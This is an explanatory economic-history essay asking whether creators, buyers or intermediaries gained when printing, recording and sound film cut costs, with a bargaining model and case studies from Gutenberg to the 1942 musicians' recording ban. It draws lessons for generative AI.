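# Who Gained When Media Became Cheaper to Make and Copy, and What That Suggests About AI

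## The claim, and how a gain from lower costs is divided

Printing, sound recording, radio broadcasting, music streaming and online stock photography (the sale of ready-made pictures) each cut the cost of making, copying or delivering creative works. Three groups can gain from such a cut. Buyers gain if prices fall. Creators, such as writers, composers, performers and photographers, gain if their pay rises. Intermediaries, the firms between creators and audiences, gain if they keep the saving as profit. They include publishers, record labels, radio networks and picture agencies, as well as platforms such as Spotify and YouTube, which carry other people's works and decide what audiences see or hear first.

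Many critics of the media business argue that intermediaries usually gain the most when media becomes cheaper to make or copy. Their view matters more now that generative AI models can produce text, images and music on request. If they are right that cheaper copying mainly enriched publishers and platforms, cheaper production may mainly enrich AI developers, the companies that train and sell large AI models, and that money may give them influence over the rules for AI.

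### The lunch-money argument

The best-known recent version of the claim is in *Chokepoint Capitalism*, where Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer, and Rebecca Giblin, a copyright scholar, argue that a few large companies have captured the markets for books, music, news and video (Doctorow and Giblin, 2022). Doctorow summarized the argument in *What is Chokepoint Capitalism?* on his blog, Pluralistic. A company gathers an audience and makes it hard for people to leave, for instance by using digital locks that tie every purchase to one seller's apps, or by buying up competitors. Creators who want to reach that audience then have to accept the company's terms. Refusing achieves little, because the other labels, studios or publishers offer much the same contract.

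Doctorow compares creators to a child who loses their lunch money to bullies. Giving the child twice as much only makes the bullies richer. The lunch money stands for copyright. When legislators lengthen or widen it, creators have more to sell, but companies take the new rights in the same contracts as the old ones.

Doctorow's main example is sampling, the use of snippets of existing recordings in new music. Early hip-hop musicians did not pay for samples. After a court decision went against them, they began to buy licences, and for a while the fees helped older Black musicians whom labels had long underpaid. Then the labels changed their standard contracts so that artists signed away their sampling rights. Musicians without a label contract found it very hard to license samples, so the new right gave the labels more power over musicians. The right also made some records impossible to sell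 at a profit. By one estimate Doctorow cites, the Beastie Boys would have lost $19.8 million on 2.5 million sales of *Paul's Boutique* if they had paid for every sample.

Doctorow makes a broader claim in Pluralistic's *Copyright won't solve creators' Generative AI problem*, that over 40 years copyright expanded and the entertainment industry became larger and more profitable, while creators' share of the profits fell. He attributes this to the structure of the market, which has five big publishers, four big studios, three big labels and one dominant seller of ebooks and audiobooks. EFF, a digital-rights group that Doctorow advises, makes the same claim. Neither piece gives figures for the fall in creators' share. Doctorow has since applied the argument to AI in a lecture, Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), where he predicts that media companies would write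 any new right over AI training into their standard contracts. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) uses the lunch-money comparison to argue against a licensing requirement for AI.

Doctorow accepts that copyright helps creators when many buyers compete for their work, because creators can then play the buyers off against each other. His argument is about new rights in markets with concentrated buyers, but it extends easily to machines that make copying cheaper. Like a new right, cheaper copying increases the money to be divided between creator and publisher, and a publisher strong enough to take the gain from one could presumably take the gain from the other.

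### The opposite expectation

There is also good reason to expect cheap tools to weaken intermediaries. Much of a publisher's or label's power came from being able to pay for printing, studio time and distribution, which most creators could not afford. When those things become cheap, creators can do without the firm, more works reach the market, and sellers have to compete harder for buyers.

Waldfogel (2022), in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets*, gives evidence that some of this has happened. Authors once needed a publisher's contract, and musicians needed a label's investment. Many no longer do, because of Amazon's self-publishing system, cheap recording software and online distribution. In 2012, more than a tenth of the books on *USA Today*'s weekly list of 150 bestsellers had started out self-published, and in romance the share was over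 40%. Buyers gained from the variety. Nobody can reliably predict which works will succeed, so some of the extra songs released because costs are low become hits. Waldfogel and a co-author estimate that a tripling of new songs gave listeners about 20 times the benefit they got from online shops stocking slow sellers. Much of the new supply is also cheap. In a summary of Waldfogel's earlier work, the American Economic Association describes music, ebooks and television that people can get on their phones for little or nothing.

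Waldfogel found that creators' total earnings rose while average earnings per worker fell. Some of that fall may reflect a change in who counts as a creator. If thousands of part-timers start to publish and earn a little each, the average drops even if nobody earns less than before. A falling average is therefore consistent with both the lunch-money argument and its opposite.

The older intermediaries did not clearly gain either. According to US Economic Census figures that Waldfogel reports, the revenue of American book publishers fell from $38.1 billion in 2002 to $29.1 billion in 2017, after inflation, and that of the sound recording industry fell from $20.9 billion to $13.5 billion. These figures would not include income that moved to online platforms, so intermediaries as a group may have lost money, or new ones may have replaced the old.

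### Surplus, rent and scarce assets

Economists define the surplus from a work as its value to buyers minus the cost of supplying it. If a reader would pay up to 15 for a book that costs 4 to print and sell, the surplus is 11. At a price of 10, the reader keeps 5 of it, and the author and publisher have 6 to share. When the cost falls, the pass-through is the part of the reduction that reaches buyers as a lower price. It tends to be large where sellers compete and small where one firm controls the supply.

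Economic rent is income above what a person or firm needs to keep supplying something. *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (O'Reilly, 2024) gives the example of a drug whose patent runs out. When other firms start to sell the drug, its price drops, and the drop shows how large the rent was. O'Reilly separates rents that reward an innovation until competitors catch up from rents that a powerful firm extracts from its customers and suppliers after growth has slowed. The first firm to use a cheaper way of copying will normally earn some rent, but the rent will last only if something keeps other firms from doing the same.

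In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why firms that invent things so often fail to profit from them. An invention earns money only in combination with other things, such as factories, distribution, marketing and repair services, which he called complementary assets. Some of these are generic. A plant that makes running shoes uses mostly general equipment, so the inventor of a new shoe can hire one on ordinary terms. Other assets are specialised to the invention, and few firms own them. If rivals can easily copy the invention but cannot easily get hold of the specialised asset, the asset's owner is in the stronger position. In a revised version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece writes that owners with an airtight monopoly over such assets could conceivably take all the profit from an invention that is easy to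 copy, though he calls these instances rare. Strong legal protection helps the inventor by giving it time to build or buy the missing assets.

Teece's leading example is EMI, a British company that sold records as well as electronics. EMI developed the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional X-ray images of the body, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not supply. General Electric and a smaller firm, Technicare, which already sold and serviced medical equipment, built their own scanners. EMI, whose engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight.

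In media, copying technology is often available for any firm to buy. Catalogues of popular works, broadcast licences and established audiences are harder to get. Shapiro (2026) argues in *Coordination is King* that influence over what people choose to watch or hear is now harder to get too.

### A rule for the split

Scarce assets matter in a negotiation because they determine what each side could get without the other, which economists call its outside option. An author's outside option might be the income from self-publishing, and a publisher's might be the profit from publishing a different book.

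In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to the problem of how two bargainers divide a gain. In the version useful here, the creator receives

d_c + b(V − d_c − d_p)

where V is the price minus the cost per copy, d_c and d_p are the outside options of the creator and the publisher, also per copy, and b is the creator's bargaining weight, a number between 0 and 1. Each side first gets what it could have had anyway. The two then share whatever is left, with a fraction b going to the creator and 1 − b to the publisher. Formally, if x is the creator's payment, this is the x that makes (x − d_c)^b × (V − x − d_p)^(1−b) as large as possible, when both sides value money in proportion to its amount.

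*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) supports this rule with two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, the parties are impatient and prefer to settle sooner. In the other, talks may break down at any moment. As the impatience or the risk of breakdown becomes very small, both models lead to Nash's solution. In the first model, the more patient side gets more. If a creator discounts next year's money at 20% and a publisher at 5%, the creator's weight is 5/(5 + 20), or 0.2. Needing money soon for rent is therefore enough to weaken a musician's bargaining position.

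In the simpler case of equal weights, b = 1/2, a book with a price of 10 and a cost of 4 has a V of 6. The creator's outside option is 1 and the publisher's is 2, which leaves 3 for them to split equally. The table shows this starting point and three things that might happen when the cost falls to 1.

| | Price | Cost | V | Outside options (creator, publisher) | Creator gets | Publisher gets | Buyers save |
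|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1, 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | – |
| Cost falls, nothing else changes | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1, 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Cost falls and the technology supplies substitutes for the creator's work | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0, 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Cost falls and new publishers enter | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

If only the cost changes, the creator and the publisher each gain 1.5, and buyers gain nothing. The publisher earns more than the creator only because it already did before the change, so the claim that intermediaries are the main winners is false in this case.

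Suppose the technology that makes copies cheap also lets the publisher fill its list with substitutes for this creator's work, while the creator's other customers disappear. The creator now gets 2, less than before the cost fell, and the publisher gets 7. The creator's bargaining weight is still one half, so the whole loss comes from the change in outside options.

When new publishers enter the market, the creator and publisher both earn less per copy, and buyers gain more than the entire cost saving. The price fell by 5 although the cost fell by only 3, because competition also reduced the margin that the creator and publisher share. The creator's total income could still rise, since more people buy a book at 5 than at 10, but sales would have to grow by two thirds just to match the creator's original income. New publishers might also bid for the creator's work, which would raise the creator's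 outside option. Even if that rose to 2, the most this deal could support, the creator would get 2 a copy, which is still less than at the start.

The lunch-money argument corresponds to a weight of zero for creators. A publisher that refuses to negotiate its standard contract makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and in bargaining models the side that makes all the offers has all the power. If the cost in the example fell from 4 to 1, the creator would still get 1, while the publisher's income would rise from 5 to 8. Creators' pay would depend only on their outside options. This claim can be tested against history. If creators' pay rose with V while their outside options stayed the same, their weight was above zero.

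Economists disagree about how much outside options matter. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show that in face-to-face haggling an alternative worse than the deal has no effect, because the threat to walk away is not believable. On that view, two equally patient parties who earn nothing while they argue would split V evenly, unless one of them could get more than half elsewhere. If V is 9 and the publisher's alternative is worth 5, the publisher gets 5 and the creator 4, so the creator loses much less than in the table. Substitutes still hurt the creator, but how much depends on which model fits the market.

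The same work applies to strikes, where the relevant fallback is what each side earns during the stoppage. A strike fund raises the creators' fallback and a halt in production lowers the company's, so a union can improve its members' pay without a change in copyright. Doctorow, too, prefers collective bargaining to new rights, and he notes that unionised voice actors have got companies to remove contract clauses that claimed the right to train AI on their voices.

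### Four questions for each case

Nobody recorded the bargaining power of eighteenth-century authors or radio songwriters, but we can use records of prices, contracts, incomes and statutes to ask the same four questions about each technology.

1. What became cheap? A technology that lowers the cost of copying a creator's work leaves the creator necessary. One that lowers the cost of making a rival work may not.
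2. Who controlled what stayed scarce? The owner of the catalogue, the licence or the audience had the better outside option, and this was not always the firm that introduced the technology.
3. How did prices and each party's income move? Income per copy, total income and share of revenue can go in different directions, and an average can fall because more people entered the trade.
4. What law did the winners obtain? Copyright terms, broadcasting licences and compulsory licences, which let anyone use a work for a set fee without the owner's consent, all change what each side can get without a deal. Some of the gains from cheap copying paid for the lobbying that produced them.

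## Printing, 1450 to 1840: financiers, booksellers, readers and authors

Before printing, scribes copied Europe's books by hand. Around 1450, Johannes Gutenberg began printing in the German city of Mainz with movable type, small metal letters that a printer could arrange into a page, ink and press onto paper hundreds of times, then reuse for another page. Each extra copy cost little more than its paper and the labour of pressing it, but the printer had to pay for the press, the type and months of wages before selling anything. Though he came from a wealthy family, Gutenberg had to borrow the money.

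### Gutenberg and Fust

In 1448 Gutenberg borrowed 150 guilders with a relative's help, according to *Gutenberg and his time in data*, a Mainz timeline of his life. From about 1450 Johann Fust, a Mainz lawyer and moneylender, lent him 800 guilders at 6% interest, with the printing equipment as security. Probably in 1452 Fust put in another 800 as a partner in the venture, described in the documents as "the work of the books". The workshop printed about 180 copies of its main product, a Latin Bible with 42 lines to the column. About 30 were on parchment, and unbound sections were on sale in Frankfurt by the autumn of 1454.

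Fust sued Gutenberg in 1455. Only one document from the case survives, a record that the notary Ulrich Helmasperger drew up on 6 November. Fust wanted his money back with interest, a total of about 2,020 guilders. Gutenberg answered that the first 800 guilders were for making equipment, that Fust had told him he would not collect the interest, and that the money had arrived late and in parts. He offered to account for the second 800 but denied owing interest on it. The court told Gutenberg to submit accounts and to repay anything he had spent outside the joint business. He also had to pay interest if Fust had borrowed the money to lend it, and Fust swore that he had.

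The record ends there, and nobody knows what the accounts showed or how much Gutenberg paid. The Morgan Library & Museum's *Who Was Gutenberg* concludes only that Fust seems to have taken over the business. A later printing gives some support to this. In 1480 Peter Schöffer, Fust's witness in the suit, printed a papal indulgence (a certificate remitting punishment for sins) with headings in the type of the 42-line Bible. Bridwell Library's *Papal Indulgence 1480* infers that Fust and Schöffer had acquired the type in late 1455.

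Bridwell Library's *Gutenberg, Fust, and Schoeffer* describes their firm as the first lasting printing business in Europe. The firm produced a psalter in three colours in 1457. Gutenberg lost his best equipment but was not ruined. *Start the Presses!*, Hone's review of a recent biography by Eric Marshall White, describes Gutenberg printing schoolbooks and single sheets after the split, and a large Latin dictionary in the 1460s. From 1465 the archbishop of Mainz gave him grain, wine and clothing and freed him from taxes.

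Fust's advantage came from the loan agreement. If the partnership failed, he had a claim on the press and type, while Gutenberg would be left with debts. In terms of the bargaining rule, Fust had a much better outside option. But his security covered only one workshop, and he had no legal right to stop anyone else from printing.

### Why readers gained

For some decades, the scarce resource in printing was knowledge. Only a few men in Mainz knew how to cast type, and the first known published description of the method dates from 1540 (Dittmar 2011, *Information Technology and Economic Change*). But the men who knew it set up presses in other cities, usually the nearer ones first, and printing reached much of Europe by 1500. Dittmar estimates that book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500.

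Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, studied how the number of printers in a city affected what they printed. They also assembled archival prices for manuscripts and printed books from before and after Gutenberg, which they described in an article for the London School of Economics. Book prices fell by 2.4% a year for more than a century. Part of the fall came from changes in the books themselves. After adjusting for differences in content, format, illustration and coloured ink, the fall was 1.7% a year. Over a hundred years, a book that cost 100 at the start would cost about 9 at the first rate and about 18 at the second.

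Book prices kept falling for generations although the hand press changed little before the nineteenth century, so the press alone cannot explain the decline. Dittmar and Seabold point to competition. Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, and transporting them about 360 kilometres could add 20% to the price. Readers therefore depended on the printers in their own city, and many cities had only one. When another firm opened, prices in that city fell by 25%, and by more when the newcomer ended a monopoly.

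The 25% figure is less certain than it looks because printers chose where to settle. If they went to cities where demand was already pushing prices up, the true effect of an extra printer was larger. If they went where paper or labour was getting cheaper, competition caused only part of the fall in prices. For religious printing, the link between competition and the spread of Protestant ideas held up in a test using chance events, such as a printer's death, that changed the number of firms in a city.

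Almost nobody had the power to keep new printers out. Printing fell outside the guild rules that controlled many other trades, so anyone with the skill and enough capital could open a shop. Printers who had already paid for paper and wages needed to sell the edition, and competition from nearby printers made it hard to charge far more than cost. Many early printers fell into debt. This case is close to the last row of the earlier table, where new publishers enter.

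Authors earned little from sales because the market was small and they had weak rights over their work, but some professors gained through higher salaries. Before printing, the median professor at an Italian university earned the same as a skilled worker, though a few highly paid professors raised the average to 70–90% above that. Salaries rose sharply after printing reached Rome in the late 1460s and other Italian cities in the 1470s, most of all for those who taught anatomy, astronomy, medicine and natural philosophy. Dittmar and Seabold argue that print changed how scholars made their reputations, and that universities and governments competed to hire them. The evidence is mainly the timing, and other changes in Renaissance Italy may have contributed. If Dittmar and Seabold are right, the best-known authors gained from printing through their employers, and printing made incomes among the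 educated less equal.

### How London's booksellers closed the trade

In England, the Stationers' Company, the London guild of booksellers, printers and bookbinders, did have the power to prevent entry into the trade. In 1557 Queen Mary I gave it a royal charter that reserved almost all printing in England to its members and let its officers search for and seize illegal books. Under the Company's own rules, a member who entered a title in its register had the sole right to print it. This right had no end date, and the member could sell it or leave it to an heir. Authors, who were rarely members, usually sold a manuscript for a single fee.

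Historians disagree about why the Crown agreed to this. In older accounts, the stationers received a monopoly in return for policing heretical and seditious books, and the charter's preamble does complain of such books. More recent historians, including Peter Blayney, argue that the stationers wanted what other guilds wanted, legal standing and control of their own trade, and that censorship was not the purpose. The charter shut out competitors either way, but if the older account is right, the stationers are also an early example of intermediaries who gained market power by being useful to a government.

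The licensing law that supported the Company's control lapsed in 1695. The booksellers lobbied for a replacement, and their lobbying led to the Statute of Anne of 1710, Britain's first copyright act. It protected new books for 14 years, plus another 14 if the author was still alive, and books already in print for 21 years. The historian John Feather called it "a booksellers' act" (quoted in MacGarvie and Moser, *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*, 2013). Authors could own copyrights under the statute, but most sold them in order to be published. Of 144 titles by Scottish Enlightenment writers published between 1746 and 1800, fewer than a third stayed registered in the author's name.

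Copyrights now had an end date, and the booksellers who had paid for them tried to remove it. As the first terms ran out, they asked the Court of Chancery to stop other firms from reprinting the books. They argued that authors had a natural right to their work, that this right lasted forever under the common law, and that the booksellers had bought it. In 1769 the Court of King's Bench accepted this argument in *Millar v Taylor*, a case about *The Seasons*, a poem by James Thomson, who had died in 1748. Alexander Donaldson, an Edinburgh bookseller who specialised in cheap reprints, was also selling the poem, and Thomas Becket, one of the new owners of the rights, took him to court. In *Donaldson v Becket* (1774) the House of Lords ruled that copyright in a published book lasted only as long as the statute said. The booksellers had argued for authors' rights for about 30 years, but the income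 at stake was their own.

### After Donaldson v Becket

William St Clair, a historian of reading, treated the 1774 decision as a turning point for ordinary readers in *The Reading Nation in the Romantic Period* (2004). Publishers could now reprint older poems, plays and novels without permission, and they brought out cheap series such as John Bell's small volumes of British poets. In St Clair's account, these older works reached many people who could not afford new books, which stayed expensive.

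Economists who have studied prices across the whole trade have found no turning point. Fielding and Rogers (2017), in *Monopoly power in the eighteenth-century British book trade*, collected book prices and payments to authors and found that the century's legal changes did not lower prices. Authors' payments rose only for a time, and booksellers' mark-ups shrank gradually, but for other economic reasons. The 2014 version of the paper suggested that prices did not fall because informal collusion between publishers had replaced the legal monopoly by the end of the century. Tiihonen, Lahti and Tolonen (2024), in *Print culture and economic constraints*, applied different methods, including machine learning, to a large set of bibliographic records. They also found no evidence that legislation lowered prices, and concluded that probably only higher-income households bought new books regularly.

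The two views are partly compatible. A sharp fall in the price of Shakespeare or Thomson might not show up in an average that includes every new sermon, history and novel, but it would still have mattered to someone who wanted to read Thomson. The broader claim that the end of perpetual copyright made British books cheap looks wrong. The Lords had legally opened part of the trade, but a small group of established London firms could still agree not to reprint one another's titles. A printer who arrived in a fifteenth-century city with one press faced a much weaker group, if any.

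The 1774 ruling shortened the copyright that authors could sell, but it isn't clear whether this hurt them. MacGarvie and Moser cite a sample of 93 payments to Scottish Enlightenment writers between 1746 and 1800, in which the amounts rose independently of the ruling.

### What authors earned after 1814

Parliament lengthened copyright in 1814, almost by accident. The bill was meant to confirm that publishers had to give certain libraries free copies of new books, a requirement the publishers strongly opposed. In the last weeks before it passed, a member of Parliament who was also an author inserted a longer copyright term. Protection would last 28 years, or until the author's death if that came later.

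MacGarvie and Moser used publishers' ledgers and letters to study changes in authors' pay. Their data cover 208 works of fiction, nearly all of them novels, by 105 authors, published between 1800 and 1829. The data include nineteen publishers, but the London firm Longman published 133 of the titles. They adjusted every payment to the value of the pound in 1800 and compared titles from before and after the Act.

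| Payment per title, in 1800 pounds | 1800–1814 | 1815–1829 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, all titles | 83.93 | 169.10 | +101% |
| Median, without Walter Scott | 83.80 | 133.38 | +59% |
| Mean, all titles | 163.74 | 494.74 | +202% |
| Mean, without Walter Scott | 155.20 | 249.56 | +61% |
| Median lump sum, without Scott | 100.47 | 304.99 | +204% |
| Median, profit-sharing titles only | 53.49 | 46.49 | −13% |

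Walter Scott was by far the best-paid novelist of the time. His 15 novels after 1814 earned him about ten times as much per title as other authors received. He also had advantages that other writers lacked. In 1805 he used an inheritance to buy a third of a friend's publishing business, which then co-published many of his books. When the publisher Archibald Constable offered him £700 for the copyright of *Waverley*, his first novel, he refused and took a share of the profits instead. The seventh edition alone brought him about £456.

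Even without Scott, the median payment rose by more than half. MacGarvie and Moser write that their findings "cannot establish a causal effect"; they had no comparison group of authors unaffected by the Act. The market for novels may have been growing anyway, and Scott's success may have made publishers willing to pay more for fiction. Wages were rising too. A working man earned about £24 in 1800 and the equivalent of £35 in 1829. By those figures, the median payment for a novel by anyone other than Scott was worth about three and a half years' wages in the earlier period and a little under four in the later one.

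The Act also gave most living authors very little. The average author in the data was 43, and a 42-year-old could expect to live about 29 more years, so a lifetime term was hardly longer than the 28 years already available. The Act did remove a risk, because under the old law protection ended after 14 years if the author had died by then. Suppose a book sold steadily for 28 years, the publisher discounted future income at 5%, and the author had a one in four chance of dying in the first 14 years. Removing that risk would make the copyright worth about 9% more, and the chance that the author lived beyond 28 years would add a few per cent. Real novels did not sell steadily, which made the later years of protection worth less. Longman printed 2,000 copies of Amelia Opie's *Tales of Real Life* in 1813 and had sold all but about 15 of them by early 1816. A legal change of this size could hardly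 account for a 59% rise.

One piece of contrary evidence is that the average lump sum paid to authors under 30, who had more to gain from a lifetime term, rose from £85 to £427. That comparison uses five titles from before the Act and five from after it. Total pay for older authors other than Scott rose by an estimated 23%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The contracts are better evidence of how income was divided than the date of the Act. For 80 titles, the author received half the profits and no lump sum. Longman's first account for *Tales of Real Life* showed sales of £973 and costs of about £429, which left £272 each for Opie and the firm. Publishers kept the accounts, so an author had to trust their figures for paper, printing and advertising, but an equal split is far from the zero bargaining weight in the lunch-money argument. Giblin and Doctorow's doubts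 about copyright concern markets with uniform contracts, and novelists in the 1820s could at least sometimes get different terms.

Publishers decided which kind of contract most writers got. In a lump-sum deal, the firm paid all the costs, took the risk and kept the copyright. In 1827 Longman told the novelist Anna Bray that her last book had not sold well enough for the firm to buy the next, and offered to divide the profits instead. Her share came to about £15. Publishers paid large lump sums to writers whose books they expected to sell well, and these writers received most of the increase after 1814.

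### What readers paid

*Dead Poet's Property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2015) provides much stronger evidence that the Act raised prices. The Act doubled protection from 14 to 28 years for books whose authors had died within 14 years of the first edition, but barely changed it for books by living authors. Books by living authors could therefore serve as the comparison group, since anything that affected all books, such as growing literacy or the spread of steam printing and machine-made paper, should have shown up in both groups.

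The study covers 1,072 editions published between 1790 and 1840. After 1814 the price of books by dead authors rose by 26.28 shillings more than the price of books by living ones, an increase of 147% relative to the average post-1814 price of 17.79 shillings. Prices for the two groups had moved in parallel before the Act. The study also tested whether dead authors had simply become fashionable. Books whose authors had died between 14 and 28 years after publication already had the full 28 years of copyright, and their prices did not rise by more than those of other books. Leaving out Scott and Byron, who both died after 1814 and remained very popular, did not change the result. An effect larger than the average price of a book is surprising, and its direction is better established than its size.

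Their explanation is that a longer copyright let publishers wait longer before cutting prices. Wealthy buyers and circulating libraries, which bought novels and rented them to readers, would pay a high price for a new book. Other readers would buy later if the price came down. A publisher whose copyright was about to expire had to cut the price soon to sell to these readers before competitors brought out cheap editions.

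A simple version of the paper's model shows where the money came from. Suppose copies cost nothing to make and readers value a book at anything from 0 to 1, spread evenly. If copyright lasts one period, the publisher earns the most by charging 1/2. Half the readers buy, and the rest get the book free when the copyright ends. If copyright lasts two periods, the best prices are 2/3 in the first and 1/3 in the second. The publisher's income per potential reader rises from 1/4 to 1/3. If nobody minds waiting, readers' total benefit falls by the same amount, from 1/4 to 1/6. The model assumes that readers do not anticipate the later price cut. If they do, the first price still rises, but by less.

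British readers had few ways around these prices. Publishers in continental Europe and the United States ignored British copyright, but excise officers had orders to search luggage for foreign reprints that travellers might resell. When the more expensive books were by dead authors, heirs might still receive half the profits under old agreements. But if the author had sold the copyright outright, as happened with more than half the novels in the payments study, the publisher owed the family nothing.

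## Recorded sound, 1900 to 1960: displaced musicians, labels and a union fund

When mechanical music first went on sale in the United States, copyright law did not cover it. Around 1900, the player piano, which played from holes punched in a roll of paper, was a popular machine for hearing songs at home. Publishers and composers earned money from sheet music, but most companies that sold rolls paid them nothing because they assumed that a roll was not a copy.

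### Piano rolls and the two-cent licence

In 1902 White-Smith, a Boston music publisher, sued the Apollo Company for selling piano rolls of two of its songs, "Kentucky Babe" and "Little Cotton Dolly". White-Smith had paid the composer, Adam Geibel, royalties on more than 51,000 printed copies of "Kentucky Babe". In *White-Smith v Apollo* (1908) the Supreme Court decided for Apollo because copyright protected only copies that a person could read, and the Court did not accept that anyone could read the holes in a roll. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed with the result but suggested that Congress might change the law.

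*Punched Holes* (Paul, 2024) describes how the Aeolian Company, the biggest maker of mechanical instruments in North America, encouraged White-Smith's suit after signing secret contracts with several publishers. Aeolian promised them 10% on every roll sold for 35 years in return for the exclusive right to make rolls of the songs in their catalogues. That right would have value only if a court or Congress decided that copyright covered rolls. If that happened, Aeolian's rivals would have pianos to sell but few popular songs to play on them, since Aeolian's rolls fitted only Aeolian's machines.

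It is uncertain how close Aeolian came to cornering the market. A House committee found that Aeolian had contracts with more than 80 leading publishers and feared a "mechanical music trust". White-Smith's treasurer replied that the instrument makers had greatly exaggerated the danger. Aeolian's lawyer, Nathan Burkan, published a pamphlet arguing that the company did not have all the popular music and that its contracts did not cover phonograph records. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) points out that even on Burkan's account, Aeolian would probably have dominated the sale of rolls.

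The composers John Philip Sousa and Victor Herbert told Congress that makers of piano rolls and records used their music without paying. Congress wanted composers to be paid without giving Aeolian a monopoly, so the Copyright Act of 1909 gave song owners control over only the first mechanical recording of a song. Once an owner had allowed one, any other company could make its own without permission for 2 cents a copy. This was the first compulsory licence for recorded music. Songwriters, piano makers and record companies had agreed on a flat rate beforehand, although the record companies thought 2 cents was too much for cheap records. Congress regarded 2 cents as about 5% of the manufacturer's price.

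The 2-cent rate soon worked as a ceiling. A record company that could use a song for 2 cents had no reason to pay more, however many copies it expected to sell, and publishers who wanted as many recordings as possible often accepted less. When the law professor Harry Henn reviewed the system in 1956, for a study that appeared in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960), the rate was still 2 cents, although consumer prices had more than doubled since 1909. The payment went to the copyright owner, often a publisher, and the composer's share depended on their contract.

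Lawyers who commented on Henn's study disagreed about whether the licence still helped competition. Herman Finkelstein thought it hurt competition because it let any company record any hit. Companies all recorded the same songs, and a small label that discovered a hit lost sales when a big label released a version by a better-known artist. Joseph Dubin feared that a monopoly might return without the licence. Both could be right, since the licence stopped any firm from monopolising the songs and so gave an advantage to firms with famous performers and wide distribution.

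### Sound film and the theatre musicians

Performers got nothing from the 1909 Act because federal copyright did not protect sound recordings until 1972 (U.S. Copyright Office, *1900–1950*). A musician's pay therefore depended entirely on what an employer would offer.

For a while, new technology raised the demand for musicians. Silent films needed live music, and the spread of cinemas increased the number of theatre musicians in the United States tenfold. By 1926 there were 22,000. They made up nearly a fifth of the American Federation of Musicians, their union, and held some of the steadiest jobs in music. These figures come from *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), a history of the union based on its newspapers, official documents and interviews.

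In the same year Warner Brothers showed New York audiences the Vitaphone, which played a disc in time with the film. A theatre orchestra of 15 players at $60 a week cost $46,800 a year, not counting the conductor. Sound equipment for a house with 2,500 to 3,500 seats had a one-time cost of $13,500 to $15,000, so it paid for itself in about four months, not counting running costs. By 1929, 2,000 theatres had installed it.

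Union contracts, some with several years left to run, delayed the effect on jobs. Theatres still employed over 19,000 musicians in 1929 and paid them almost $1 million a week. A year later they employed fewer than 14,000 and paid them less than $700,000 a week. The number later settled at around 5,000. The Depression, which began in 1929, must explain part of the sudden drop, but the jobs did not come back when the economy recovered. In 1950, 9,635 cinemas had 500 seats or more, and only 458 cinemas hired any musicians.

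Film studios created about 200 new jobs for musicians, at $500 a week. If all 200 had worked every week, together they would have earned about a tenth of what theatres paid their players in 1929. Hundreds of musicians travelled to Los Angeles to look for this work, and many had to borrow money to get home. In 1929 symphony orchestras had 20 applicants for every vacancy, whereas three years earlier their managers had struggled to persuade good theatre players to change jobs.

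Theatre owners gained first, since they no longer had to pay an orchestra. Leiter's figures don't make clear how much of the saving reached audiences through cheaper tickets, or film studios through higher rental fees. Audiences did get sound films, and Leiter found little public protest when the orchestras left.

Some members wanted the union to refuse to record music for films. Its president, Joseph Weber, thought that nobody could block an invention permanently, and he feared that the studios would offer good players guaranteed salaries to leave the union. Instead, the union spent nearly $1 million over two years on a campaign against "canned music". It bought space in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines, and more than three million people sent in coupons to join its Music Defense League. Joining was free, and members did not have to promise to stay away from sound films. The campaign may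 have slowed the loss of jobs a little. By 1931 Weber admitted that the union could no longer strike successfully, because no theatre would have to close if its musicians walked out.

### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

James Petrillo, who ran the union's Chicago branch, argued instead that musicians were unlike other workers who lost jobs to machines, because they made the recordings that replaced them. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) quotes him as saying, "The iceman didn't create the refrigerator." By the late 1930s radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records in place of bands. In 1940 a federal appeals court ruled that a bandleader's rights in a performance ended when the record was sold, so musicians could not stop stations from playing it. Petrillo became the union's president that year. He concluded that the union could control records only by refusing to make them.

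From 1 August 1942 no union member could record for commercial sale. Petrillo had prepared for this by bringing the leading solo instrumentalists and the Boston Symphony, the last important non-union orchestra, into the union, so Weber's worry about defections carried less weight. The ban was very unpopular. In a Gallup poll, 73% wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo and 12% did not. The Justice Department tried to stop the ban under antitrust law, but the courts treated it as a labour dispute and refused. In February 1943 the union offered to end the ban in return for a fee on every record, which would pay to employ out-of-work musicians. The companies rejected the idea of paying people they had never hired.

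At first, the ban hardly hurt them. They had stockpiled recordings during the weeks of notice and could reissue old ones. Because of the war they were also short of shellac, the resin used in records, so they could not have pressed many more discs anyway. They tried several substitutes for the missing musicians:

- Singers recorded with choirs imitating the instruments, until Petrillo warned the best-known singers to stop.
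- Labels recorded harmonicas and ocarinas, which the union's rules did not cover, but few people wanted to buy the results.
- Some companies made secret recordings under invented names such as Peter Piper, though not many.
- A few records came in from Mexico and Cuba. The British musicians' union stopped exports from Britain.

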